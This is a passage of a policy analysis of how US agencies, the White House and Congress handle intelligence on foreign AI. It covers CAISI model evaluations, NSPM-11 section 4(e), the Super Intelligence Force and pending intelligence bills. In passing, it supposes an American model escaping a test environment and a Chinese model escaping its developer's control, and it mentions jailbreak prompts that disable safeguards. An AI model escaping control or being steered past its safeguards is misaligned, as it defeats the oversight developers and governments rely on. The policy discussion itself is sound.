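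Because CAISI can do this work without secret sources, it can publish the results. A foreign government or an American hospital choosing a model can read them, and outside researchers can challenge the method. Few of them would see a classified assessment. CAISI's engineers can also help intelligence officers ask better questions, for instance by explaining which records a developer would keep if it had really tested a model for biological dangers.

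Tests reveal less about a developer's safety record. If a model readily complies with dangerous requests, a tester who has only the model cannot tell whether the developer never tested it or found the problem and released it anyway.

Access also limits the work. Testers can run a model on their own computers if its developer publishes the weights. If the developer only offers the model through its own servers, it can see every question testers send, so this is a poor way to test sensitive questions about weapons. Learning about models that a company or military keeps to itself still requires intelligence collection.

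In June 2026, Trump moved some testing into classified channels. Executive Order 14409 requires the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Classified testers can use secret knowledge of real attacks, so they may produce better measurements, but fewer people can check or use the results.

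Budd wrote the letter because of a *Wall Street Journal* report that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its test findings. He asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let CAISI publish where possible, and argued that its public work on DeepSeek helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. In November AP reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The halt does not seem to cover everything, since NIST has announced guidance under CAISI's new name on preparing for incidents. It may apply mainly to evaluations of particular models, the publications most useful for judging foreign AI.

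### What have agencies done since July 2025?

The most complete public record of implementation is the Wilson Center's review, which runs to 27 August 2026. It sorts the 103 recommendations by how far the administration has carried them out:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Public output completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The review does not discuss the recommendation to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and it does not mention the comparisons of AI adoption by national security establishments or the joint effort on diverted chips. These omissions are weak evidence that agencies have not acted, since they would normally keep collection secret.

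Public sources show that CAISI has done at least some of what the plan asked. The Wilson Center lists CAISI's evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also lists a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3, which CAISI made jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) named tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI" as one of CAISI's five areas of focus. The review found no public sign of how other agencies use the evaluation results, whether in buying software or in protecting power stations and other infrastructure.

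Official statements about the plan have mostly concerned subjects other than foreign intelligence. According to the review, when Kratsios testified to the House Science Committee in January 2026, he summarized the plan as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. He would not necessarily have listed foreign intelligence, since his office, OSTP, does not run collection, but OSTP is one of the five participants in the recommendation.

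There may also now be a candidate for the missing lead. In October 2026 Trump put Clayton, the DNI, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, alongside officials from the Pentagon and other agencies. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that its job is to keep America ahead in AI and to deal with companies, consumers and religious organisations. Trump did not mention intelligence on foreign laboratories, though Clayton already sets collection priorities as DNI.

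From the start, critics saw problems with carrying out the plan. Montgomery and Siskind (2025), of the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called many parts of it "incomplete or unrealistic". The Center for a New American Security objected that the White House had improved the flow of information without settling what officials should do when the information is alarming. For example, all five participants might receive a report that a Chinese company was about to publish a model with dangerous biological abilities, and none would have a plan for responding.

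Jenny Marron of IAPS noted that the three executive orders issued with the plan dealt only with promoting and speeding up American AI. She asked whether the security recommendations would get their own orders, because agencies short of money and staff would have to choose which parts of the plan to carry out. For collection on foreign AI, a public directive came more than ten months later, in section 4(e) of NSPM-11.

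## What does the June 2026 memorandum require now?

In section 4(e) of NSPM-11, Trump ordered the DNI to prioritize collection and analysis on foreign AI, and the Secretary of State to plan how to share the findings with allies. These orders take up only two sentences of the memorandum, which mostly concerns how US agencies should buy, test and use AI. Agencies have to follow them, whereas the AI Action Plan only recommended such collection.

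The order attracted little attention. Trump's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, does not mention section 4(e), whereas Biden's had promised more on tracking rivals than the public text of NSM-25 contained. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments by former national security officials Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, does not discuss section 4(e) either. The assessments concentrate on the Pentagon's dispute with the American AI developer Anthropic over who controls a model once the armed forces are using it.

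### The order to the intelligence agencies

The White House wrote in section 4(e) that the DNI "shall prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The word "shall" makes this an order, but the order doesn't specify how high the priority must be. The DNI could comply by moving Chinese AI into the top tier of the NIPF or by moving it up one place, and the public would not see either change. He must act "in coordination with IC elements", so he has to involve the CIA, the NSA and the other elements, but he does not need their consent.

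The order does not name any country or mention frontier AI. The memorandum takes its definition of AI from a statute that covers almost any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. That includes a Chinese parcel-sorting system as well as a frontier model. The DNI could therefore comply while assigning most of his collectors to military drones and smuggled chips and very few to the laboratories that build frontier models.

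Taken literally, "collection" of technologies includes obtaining the technology itself as well as information about it. An agency might download an open-weight model, buy a new Chinese chip through a reseller, or try to copy the weights of an unreleased model. Testers could then examine a system that CAISI could not otherwise access.

### What has to pose a threat?

After technologies "across the AI technology stack", the order lists "AI applications and uses" and then "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to three American interests: national security, economic security and strategic competitiveness. The words "that pose a threat" could limit only governance and policies, or they could limit everything in the list. English grammar allows both, and American courts have a rule of interpretation to support each. The choice makes a considerable difference to what the DNI must prioritise:

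| Subject | If the phrase limits only governance and policies | If the phrase limits the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased Chinese model that is good at finding software flaws | Covered | Covered |
| Chinese army's use of AI to choose targets | Covered | Covered |
| French model that reads hospital scans | Covered | Covered only if it threatens a US interest |
| Chinese subsidies for open-weight models | Covered only if they threaten a US interest | Covered only if they threaten a US interest |
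| Chinese rule that requires tests before release | Covered only if it threatens a US interest | Covered only if it threatens a US interest |

The drafters probably meant the second reading. The next sentence of section 4(e) tells the Secretary of State to share findings with allies "to address these threats", which suggests that everything on the list is a threat. The second reading is also more practical, because an intelligence service can't give priority to every foreign use of AI. But it is somewhat circular, since agencies often need to collect intelligence on a technology before they can tell whether it is dangerous. A sensible DNI would treat a plausible threat as enough to justify collection.

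Governance and policies have to meet the condition on either reading. A weak Chinese testing rule could be a threat while a strict one might not be, but an analyst would have to study both to know which was a threat.

The three interests are broad. A cheap, harmless Chinese model that wins customers from American companies in Africa threatens US competitiveness, and a European regulation that raises costs for American developers arguably threatens US economic security. A threat to any one interest is presumably enough. Although "and" joins the three, it would be odd to ignore a threat to national security because it left competitiveness intact.

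The word "foreign" appears only before "AI technologies", so the order, read literally, could also cover American uses of AI and American AI policy. The drafters almost certainly meant it to apply throughout, since foreign intelligence is the IC's main business. More careful wording would have been useful, because the DNI has since taken on domestic AI policy as well.

Nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum, so in practice the DNI and his lawyers decide what it requires, unless the President corrects them.

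### What the definitions add

The White House defined the "AI technology stack" as the layers that make it possible to build and use AI. They include chips, servers and cloud services, the pipelines that prepare and label data, the models, applications for particular industries, and "security and cybersecurity measures for AI models and systems". The security layer gives an intelligence officer clear grounds for asking how a laboratory in Hangzhou protects its model weights, or whether an outsider could tamper with its training data.

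A separate definition of "AI security" covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, the standard aims of information security. A model that readily explains how to culture a pathogen can still be secure in this sense. NSPM-11 does not contain the word "safety" and has no equivalent of Biden's definition of AI safety, which covered misuse and accidents.

NSPM-11 also defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, and "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. Someone worried about loss of control would want to know how controllable and steerable a foreign model is. However, the memorandum uses these terms to describe the systems that US agencies adopt and the research that agencies should fund, and section 4(e) does not use them.

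The memorandum does not define "AI governance". Elsewhere, Trump orders a policy "for governance of AI use in national security systems", where "governance" means the rules organisations follow when they use AI themselves. If the word means the same in section 4(e), it covers a foreign company's internal rules as well as its government's laws. A developer's written policy on when to hold back a model would then count as governance, although the condition about threats would still apply.

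Trump also wrote in the memorandum's opening section that competitors use AI for military and intelligence purposes "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". That may be true, but collection under section 4(e) ought to test such claims. An analyst who found that the Chinese army kept strict human control over its AI would have to contradict the memorandum that requires the collection.

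### How the order differs from NSM-25

Although Trump rescinded NSM-25, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect national security agencies, and pointed to the emphasis in both memoranda on human responsibility for military AI. The public orders on foreign intelligence changed much more:

| | NSM-25, section 3.2(b)(i) | NSPM-11, section 4(e) |
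|---|---|---|
| Target | Foreign intelligence threats to American AI | Foreign AI technologies, uses, governance and policies |
| Lead | National Security Council staff and ODNI | DNI, with IC agencies |
| Work | A review of priorities, leading to recommendations | Continuing priority for collection and analysis |
| Deadline | 90 days | None |
| Reporting | Annual accounts to the President of all tasks | None in the public text |

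The new order requires more than Biden's did, but its means of enforcement are weaker. Trump ordered the collection itself, but the public text sets no deadline for starting it. Biden asked only for a review, which might have changed nothing, but it had a deadline and ODNI had to account for the result.

Section 4(e) provides the lead official that the Action Plan's recommendation lacked, but it drops some of the plan's participants. Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Secretary of Commerce, so the Commerce Department's CAISI has no assigned part in the work, though the DNI may still ask it for help. The Energy Department can still take part through its intelligence office, which belongs to the IC.

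According to Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, Trump also replaced Biden's voluntary AI tests with testing inside the national security agencies and made it a condition of their contracts. The new tests should show whether a system works well enough for an American commander to rely on it. They would apply to a foreign model only if an agency chose to examine one.

### Sharing findings with allies

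The Secretary of State must consult the DNI when writing the strategy for allies and partners, whereas Biden gave the intelligence agencies no role in the State Department's strategy on AI norms. The purpose has also changed, as Trump wants allies to help counter the threats that the DNI's analysts identify.

For example, the CIA might learn that a Chinese model popular with Japanese manufacturers contains a backdoor. The agency would have to remove anything that could expose its source before warning Japan, and Japanese officials would then have to decide how much to trust the warning without seeing the evidence. The order requires sharing only "as appropriate", and American officials decide what is appropriate. It sets no deadline for the strategy.

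Allies are also potential targets, because a French or South Korean model is foreign AI. US officials might share their findings on DeepSeek with the French government but withhold what they had collected on a French competitor.

### Partnerships against distillation

In section 4(c), Trump gave the Secretary of War (as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense), the Energy Secretary, the DNI and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form partnerships with willing American companies. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks".

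In such an attack, a rival might open thousands of accounts with an American AI service under false names, send millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. The company can see the odd pattern of accounts but may not know who controls them. The NSA may know, and if it tells the company, the company can close the accounts. The company can in turn share the questions, which the NSA cannot otherwise see, so that the agency can learn which abilities the rival is trying to copy.

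The White House also suggested vetting employees, running joint exercises that attack systems to find their weaknesses, and securing data centres. This counterintelligence work has a deadline, unlike the collection order two paragraphs later. Its by-products could still be useful to analysts of foreign AI. For example, if a laboratory suddenly starts copying answers about virology, analysts learn something about its plans.

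The partnerships depend on trust between agencies and companies, and the dispute with Anthropic damaged that trust. According to Nguyen, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In section 3(b) of NSPM-11, Trump tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. But he allows waivers of up to a year for purposes including "threat intelligence sharing". An agency can therefore stop buying a company's models for most purposes and still work with it against Chinese distillation, if the company is willing.

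### The new classified annex

The classified annex to NSPM-11 was due by 3 September 2026. The White House said only that the annex would "address sensitive national security issues"; Biden's officials had said more about theirs. The NSPM-11 text and fact sheet date from June, so they cannot show whether the White House met the deadline. The White House did not have to announce the annex, so the lack of an announcement would not mean that the annex was late.

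Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June, presumably along with Biden's annex. If that annex had ordered collection on Chinese laboratories, the order lost its force up to three months before a replacement was due. Collection could have continued under the NIPF alone, because its rankings stay in place until the DNI changes them. The same applies to the top-tier priority that Biden's staff announced for foreign operations against American AI companies.

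If the new annex exists, it could remove much of the uncertainty in section 4(e) by naming countries, companies or questions. But it might equally cover only American weapons and networks.

### The executive orders of June and September

On 2 June, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. Its stated policy, published in the Federal Register (2026), includes protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The order uses a classified benchmark for cyber abilities to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers who join the voluntary framework may ask whether a model they are still building is likely to qualify, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access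 to new AI before anyone else*.

The provisions described in these reports concern testing, cyber defence, grants and hiring, none of which is a foreign-intelligence task. The NSA could still use the benchmark to compare a downloaded Chinese model directly with the best American systems.

Executive Order 14434, of 29 September, introduced the term "super intelligence". The term does not apply to statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), so it should not change the scope of section 4(e), which relies on a statutory definition. But it could confuse readers of later intelligence reports. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and an official assessment of Chinese "super intelligence" may now be about ordinary chatbots.

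### Who carries out the order?

Jay Clayton, a lawyer, took office as DNI on 3 August 2026, a month before the annex was due. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that he spent more than two decades at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped set up the cybersecurity practice. He then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, where his cases included espionage. According to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), he called AI a "game changer" at his confirmation hearing and said that when something is "both an opportunity and a threat, you better get your arms around it".

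He inherited a smaller office after Gabbard announced in August 2025 that she would cut ODNI by more than 40%. The cut won't necessarily reduce the number of spies or intercepts aimed at foreign AI, since the CIA, the NSA and other agencies do most of the collecting. But section 4(e) is so broad that ODNI's staff must make many decisions about priorities and requirements. If few people are available to make them, agencies may relabel work they were already doing.

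Technical knowledge is also scarce. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists. He gave officials until 3 October to start an AI training course for national security staff and to begin setting up a "Strategic Reserve" of outside experts. Such experts could tell a collector what records a real biological safety test would leave. But Washington Technology reported in June that the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme begun in December 2025, had brought in only ten employees.

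### The Super Intelligence Force

Since October, Clayton has also chaired the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

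The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Most public knowledge of the charter comes from a *Wall Street Journal* account, which the Hindustan Times relays in *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force must review the risks of AI and how companies now report hacks and other incidents. It must then recommend improvements to the government's response under existing legal powers. Officials told the *Journal* that industry would remain the main manager of risk.

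The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and Wiles, which puts the report in February 2027 if the period began with the first meeting. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of overregulation. The charter reportedly also proposes asking whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The White House may extend the Force's term or transfer its work to an agency.

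At the first meeting, the members agreed to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. They commissioned a risk study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, will lead the study, and Michael will lead a committee on reporting and response. Michael's work includes designing a system for laboratories to warn the government early about hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

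These subjects are close to a developer's catastrophic-risk posture, but they concern American developers. Published accounts of the charter and the first meeting describe no foreign intelligence task for the Force. Foreign governments appear mainly as a reason to hurry. Clayton told the *Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of adversaries.

The Justice Department has since set up a related task force that does have a foreign element. Under a memorandum of 13 October, which the department announced on 5 November, the group will protect American leadership in AI against misuse of the technology by foreign states, criminal organisations and others. It is also the department's main contact with Clayton's Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its work is law enforcement, which might lead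 to an indictment of people who distilled an American model for a Chinese company and so make some of the evidence public.

### Should one official hold both jobs?

Clayton can use what he learns in one job to ask better questions in the other. If an American laboratory reported that one of its models had escaped from a test environment, he could ask the intelligence community the next day whether any Chinese laboratory had seen the same behaviour and how it had responded. An official who dealt only with foreign intelligence might not hear of the American incident for months, or might not understand why it mattered. Clayton's findings on foreign AI would also reach domestic policymakers without passing through several departments.

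The agencies appear to want a larger part in domestic AI policy. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a *Washington Post* report that they had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models because of the cyber and security risks. Gold (2026) wrote in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton had received "mostly positive marks" in Washington as chair.

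The main argument against the arrangement is that Clayton now has a policy to defend, because he has said publicly that America must be first. An assessment that Chinese laboratories were two years behind, or had slowed down to fix a dangerous flaw, would weaken the case for speed, while one that described them as close and careless would strengthen it. Analysts would know which conclusion was more useful to their director. Their legal duty of independence is a limited safeguard, because a slanted assessment is hard to detect when few people outside the executive branch may read it.

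The double role could also make a laboratory, especially one with many foreign customers, hesitate to describe an embarrassing failure to a group under the head of the intelligence agencies. Chinese researchers might become warier of safety talks with American counterparts if they assumed that every answer went to Clayton. The Force may reduce laboratories' reluctance a little by having Michael handle incident reports and Ferguson handle law enforcement, but both men work under Clayton there.

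Democrats in Congress have criticised the Force on other grounds. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorisation, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections.

The danger of slanted analysis seems to outweigh the benefits, because the benefits do not require the DNI to chair the Force. A DNI could hear about American incidents as an ordinary member. If Trump keeps the arrangement, Clayton could limit the damage by keeping the analysts who assess foreign laboratories out of the Force's work and by giving the congressional intelligence committees those analysts' full assessments.

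## What has Congress required agencies to report about foreign AI?

In December 2025, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) required the Pentagon to assess any pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by America's adversaries, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to write a strategy for intelligence on emerging technologies. The act also contains that year's intelligence authorization act. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would add several duties, but the full Senate had not yet voted on the bill when the committee published its report on it in August 2026.

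Together, the provisions below cover capability, military use, theft and supply chains. None requires a report on how foreign developers keep their models safe.

| Section | Status | Responsible | Due | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1535, steering committee | Law | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Report by 31 January 2027 | Capability and military use |
| 6623, technology strategy | Law | DNI | 16 February 2026 | Foreign intelligence on emerging technologies in general |
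| 6601, security guidance | Law | NSA director | No date set | Theft, sabotage and supply chains |
| 701, sharing with AI companies | Bill | NSA director | 180 days after enactment | Theft and misuse of American AI |
| 708, research on hostile AI | Bill | Head of the IC's research agency | Start within 90 days of enactment | Attacks on the IC's own systems |
| 709, export assessments | Bill | DNI | 90 days before a licence or agreement | Proliferation, capability and military use |
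| 710, flaws in AI systems | Bill | NSA director | 90 days after enactment | Security weaknesses |

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Senator Mike Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon in July 2025 (U.S. Congress, *S. 2604*, 2025). That December, House and Senate negotiators included a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, in their compromise defence bill, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

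The enacted text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The Secretary of Defense had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet at least every three months. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. Other members include the second-in-command of each armed service, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The Secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department, such as the NSA, but the section lists no seat for the CIA, ODNI or CAISI. Officials who buy AI or would use it in combat will therefore probably outnumber those who study foreign laboratories.

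Three of the committee's six duties concern the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI. A fourth is to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from frontier models and AI agents to new kinds of chip. The last two concern adversaries. The committee must assess the "technological, operational, and doctrinal trajectories" of their use of AI, including any attempt to develop AGI. It must also analyse the threats from that use and develop ways to defend against them.

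In section 1535, Congress told the committee to consider "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence", but only in the Pentagon's own systems. The word "doctrinal" leaves some room to study human control of AI abroad, because a military's doctrine covers matters such as when an officer must approve an attack. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control in a laboratory accident, no adversary would be "using" it, so the incident would fit poorly under the duty to analyse threats. It would fit better under the duty to assess work on AGI, since an accident can slow a project down or reveal how far it has progressed.

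Lawfare pointed out that Congress did not define AGI, and describes it as AI that could automate most of the work that now requires human thinking. The committee can choose a different definition, and its conclusion about China may depend on that choice. A Chinese company may advertise its pursuit of AGI and mean only a good all-purpose assistant, or avoid the term while trying to automate its own researchers.

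The act's neighbouring sections suggest that the steering committee may focus less on foreign AI than on the Pentagon's own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Congress also ordered a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models and a task force to build isolated environments for experiments. LawAI's commentary on the act groups the committee with these measures and with security rules for buying AI.

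The Deputy Secretary must send a report of the findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The report should show how the Pentagon has interpreted its duty to assess adversaries, although the most useful passages may be in a classified annex. The section expires on 31 December 2027, so Congress will get only one report unless it extends the committee.

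### A strategy for intelligence on technology

Section 6623 is closer to an instruction to intelligence collectors. Congress gave the DNI 60 days to develop a strategy for coordinating the "collection, processing, analysis, and dissemination" of foreign intelligence on critical and emerging technologies. The duty does not name AI, but the section is in a title headed "Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies", so AI is almost certainly included. However, the strategy also covers every other emerging technology, and the DNI could comply by giving AI a few paragraphs.

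The strategy must also cover sharing intelligence with departments responsible for research, science, regulation, public health and export controls. For example, if the CIA learned that a Chinese developer was about to publish a model with dangerous knowledge of pathogens, a good strategy would already specify who should warn CAISI and health officials and how much they could be told.

If ODNI met its deadline, the strategy was in place almost four months before Trump signed NSPM-11. The two orders would complement each other, since a coordination strategy doesn't establish how important a subject is, and section 4(e) made foreign AI a priority without specifying how agencies should divide the work.

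### Laws and warnings about theft

Congress has written far more about the theft of American AI than about reporting on foreign AI. According to Lawfare, it gave the NSA's AI Security Center a basis in law in the previous year's defence act. Section 6601 then required the NSA's director to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. The director must identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would "contribute to progress made by nation-state adversaries" if those adversaries gained access.

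To write this guidance well, the NSA needs to know what foreign laboratories lack. If Chinese developers had enough good engineers but poor training data, for example, American companies should guard their data most closely. The guidance could therefore draw on and add to intelligence about foreign capability. Section 6601 also allows the NSA to work with outside groups on "artificial intelligence model safety and security", but only as part of writing the guidance. It doesn't direct the NSA to study safety at foreign laboratories.

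Another section required the DNI to write rules for removing DeepSeek's application from the IC's national security systems. Congress also required exceptions for research and national security, which allow analysts to keep studying the application.

In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Former officials can criticise more freely than serving ones, but they may not know about recent classified work.

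The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in the government's contact with leading AI companies about foreign spying. It directed the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI to brief these companies and share threat intelligence with them. It also favoured faster security clearances, or one-time access to classified information, for leading developers and researchers.

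Section 701 of the Senate bill would set up a three-year trial in which the NSA shares intelligence with AI developers, including intelligence on distillation. The trial overlaps with the partnerships in NSPM-11, but the bill would also require a report to Congress before the trial ends. Only developers that supply the IC or the Defense Department could take part. A developer that lost its government contracts would therefore stop receiving the intelligence, even if its models were still among those Chinese companies most wanted to copy.

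### What would the 2027 bill add on foreign AI?

Section 709 would give analysts the most work. The DNI would have to give the President and the intelligence committees a written risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Secretary licensed an export of AI technology, which the bill defines as American model weights, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips. Each assessment would cover the recipient country's export controls, its dealings with China and Russia, and the likely military and surveillance uses. It would also cover the effect on America's lead in frontier AI, so analysts would need a current estimate of Chinese progress.

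The committee said it knew of no formal way to get such an assessment to the President and Congress before an important export. Its bill may be too broad, since it makes no exception for small or routine licences. The National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that writes the IC's joint judgements, would produce the assessments, but ODNI has been shrinking. If analysts had to assess every licence, they might soon copy most of the text from one report to the next.

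The same duty would apply before the United States joined "an agreement on artificial intelligence with a foreign government". This is the part of the bill most closely related to foreign safety practice. If Washington and Beijing were about to agree that developers must test models for biological dangers before release, for example, the DNI would have to analyse the agreement's risks. The DNI could hardly do that well without finding out whether Chinese laboratories already ran such tests and whether anyone could detect cheating. But the bill's ten required topics mostly concern exports, leaks and competitive advantage. None mentions safety tests or safeguards, so an analyst could cover all ten without examining either.

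In section 708, the committee would direct the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the IC's research agency, to study what happens when a hostile AI system encounters the IC's own AI. The agency would run experiments with frontier models and consider attacks in which AI systems interact directly. The experiments might reveal unintended behaviour, which is relevant to loss of control, but their purpose would be to protect American networks. A companion study on how AI might cause accidental escalation with another country covers only the IC's use of AI.

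Section 710 of the bill would require the NSA to report on whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which officials decide whether to disclose a security flaw that the government has found, can handle flaws in AI systems. The definition of such flaws is not limited to American systems. It includes attacks that "circumvent or degrade the safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms" of a system, where alignment is the effort to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend.

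The NSA might discover, for example, that a simple prompt disables the safeguards of a popular Chinese model. It could keep the flaw secret for its own operations, or it could tell the developer so that terrorists could not use the same prompt. Section 710 might lead officials to weigh these options properly, but it would apply only to flaws the government had already found. It would not require anyone to assess foreign safeguards.

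### Closer questions about biotechnology and the Moon

Congress has given the agencies much more specific intelligence duties on other Chinese technologies than on AI. The 2026 act required a National Intelligence Estimate, the IC's most authoritative joint assessment, of China's advances in biotechnology. Six intelligence organisations had to name a senior official for the subject, and the DNI had to count exactly how many people in each agency worked on biotechnology threats and on biological weapons. The act also required a strategy for "addressing intelligence gaps" about Chinese investment in American biotechnology.

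The act's subtitle on AI has no equivalent of any of these. Its provisions on chief AI officers concern the agencies' own use of AI.

In August 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee took a similar approach to cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. It directed the Director of National Intelligence to assess how well the intelligence community can collect intelligence on China's plans there. The director must also plan for more staff and better collection, and estimate the plan's cost for each of the next five years.

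A similar order on Chinese AI would show Congress whether section 4(e) of NSPM-11 had changed anything. Adding a sentence on testing, safeguards and accidents could extend the order to catastrophic risk, and the statutory reports on Russian nuclear safety would be a precedent. The committees may already have requested this information in a classified annex. Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich voted against the 2027 bill partly because of activities its annex supports, but they did not publicly identify the activities.

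### Advice to Congress

Outside groups have proposed further reporting. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals from an organisation that supports veterans in Congress, includes one that would require the Pentagon's annual report on China's military to assess progress towards AGI. If Congress enacted this, it would receive an assessment every year, whereas the steering committee is required to provide only one. The proposal does not mention safety.

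Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to advise it on China, but the commission cannot give agencies orders. Its 2024 annual report recommended that Congress fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. This recommendation was about American capability and would not in itself have required any report on Chinese laboratories, although a government in a race would want to know how close its rival was.

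### What does a statute add to a presidential directive?

The most obvious advantage of legislation is durability. Trump rescinded NSM-25 less than 20 months after Biden signed it, whereas the NSA's AI Security Center gained its legal basis under Biden and new duties under Trump. The 2027 bill would write ODNI's standards for analysis into law, according to the committee's report. That would make it harder for a DNI who also runs domestic AI policy, as Clayton does, to relax them.

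But statutes don't always last longer than presidential memoranda. Section 1535 expires more than a year before Trump's term ends, so NSPM-11 could remain in effect after it. Congress also repeals old reporting requirements, and the 2027 bill would end reports and briefings that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative.

Reports required by statute also inform Congress, whose members can question officials about the findings and change the law in response. The public text of NSPM-11 requires no report on what agencies have done under section 4(e), so members have to ask. Senator Michael Bennet wrote in the committee's report that the Constitution allows Congress to direct the production of intelligence for its oversight work. He was arguing for an assessment of settler violence in the West Bank, but the same power would cover an assessment of safety at Chinese laboratories.

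Congress can also give directions outside the text of a law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which both intelligence committees negotiated, directs the executive branch to comply with all the directions in the committees' separate reports. The Senate committee's report on the 2027 bill also contains its order for export assessments, so the order could survive there even if negotiators removed section 709.

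It is harder to tell whether Congress has funded this work. Authorization acts set out what agencies may spend, but separate appropriations acts provide the money, and the bill makes the research on hostile AI conditional on an appropriation. The amounts for individual intelligence programmes are classified. The DNI has disclosed only the total request for the National Intelligence Program, $81.9 billion for fiscal year 2027, so outsiders cannot see whether any of it would pay for more work on Chinese AI.

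Agencies have neglected other statutory duties besides the Khashoggi report. In the intelligence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress required the DNI and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. A year later they had not done so. The committees complained that the IC had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries" and gave the two officials another 30 days. If the report on adversaries' pursuit of AGI is late, the public will be able to tell, because the Deputy Secretary has to publish part of it.

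## What have the agencies reported in public about foreign AI?

CAISI has published five evaluations of Chinese models since the Action Plan recommended that it assess adversaries' AI. ODNI discussed AI in its annual threat assessment in March 2026, and in September 2026 three security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. These publications show what US agencies look for when they expect outsiders to read the result, but they are a poor guide to what the agencies know. If the CIA had obtained a Chinese laboratory's own safety tests, for example, it would have good reason not to publish them, because doing so could expose the employee who supplied them.

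### Five evaluations of Chinese models

The evaluations cover models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi series) and Z.ai (the GLM series). CAISI compared these models mainly with systems from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Chinese models | Published | Named American comparisons | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
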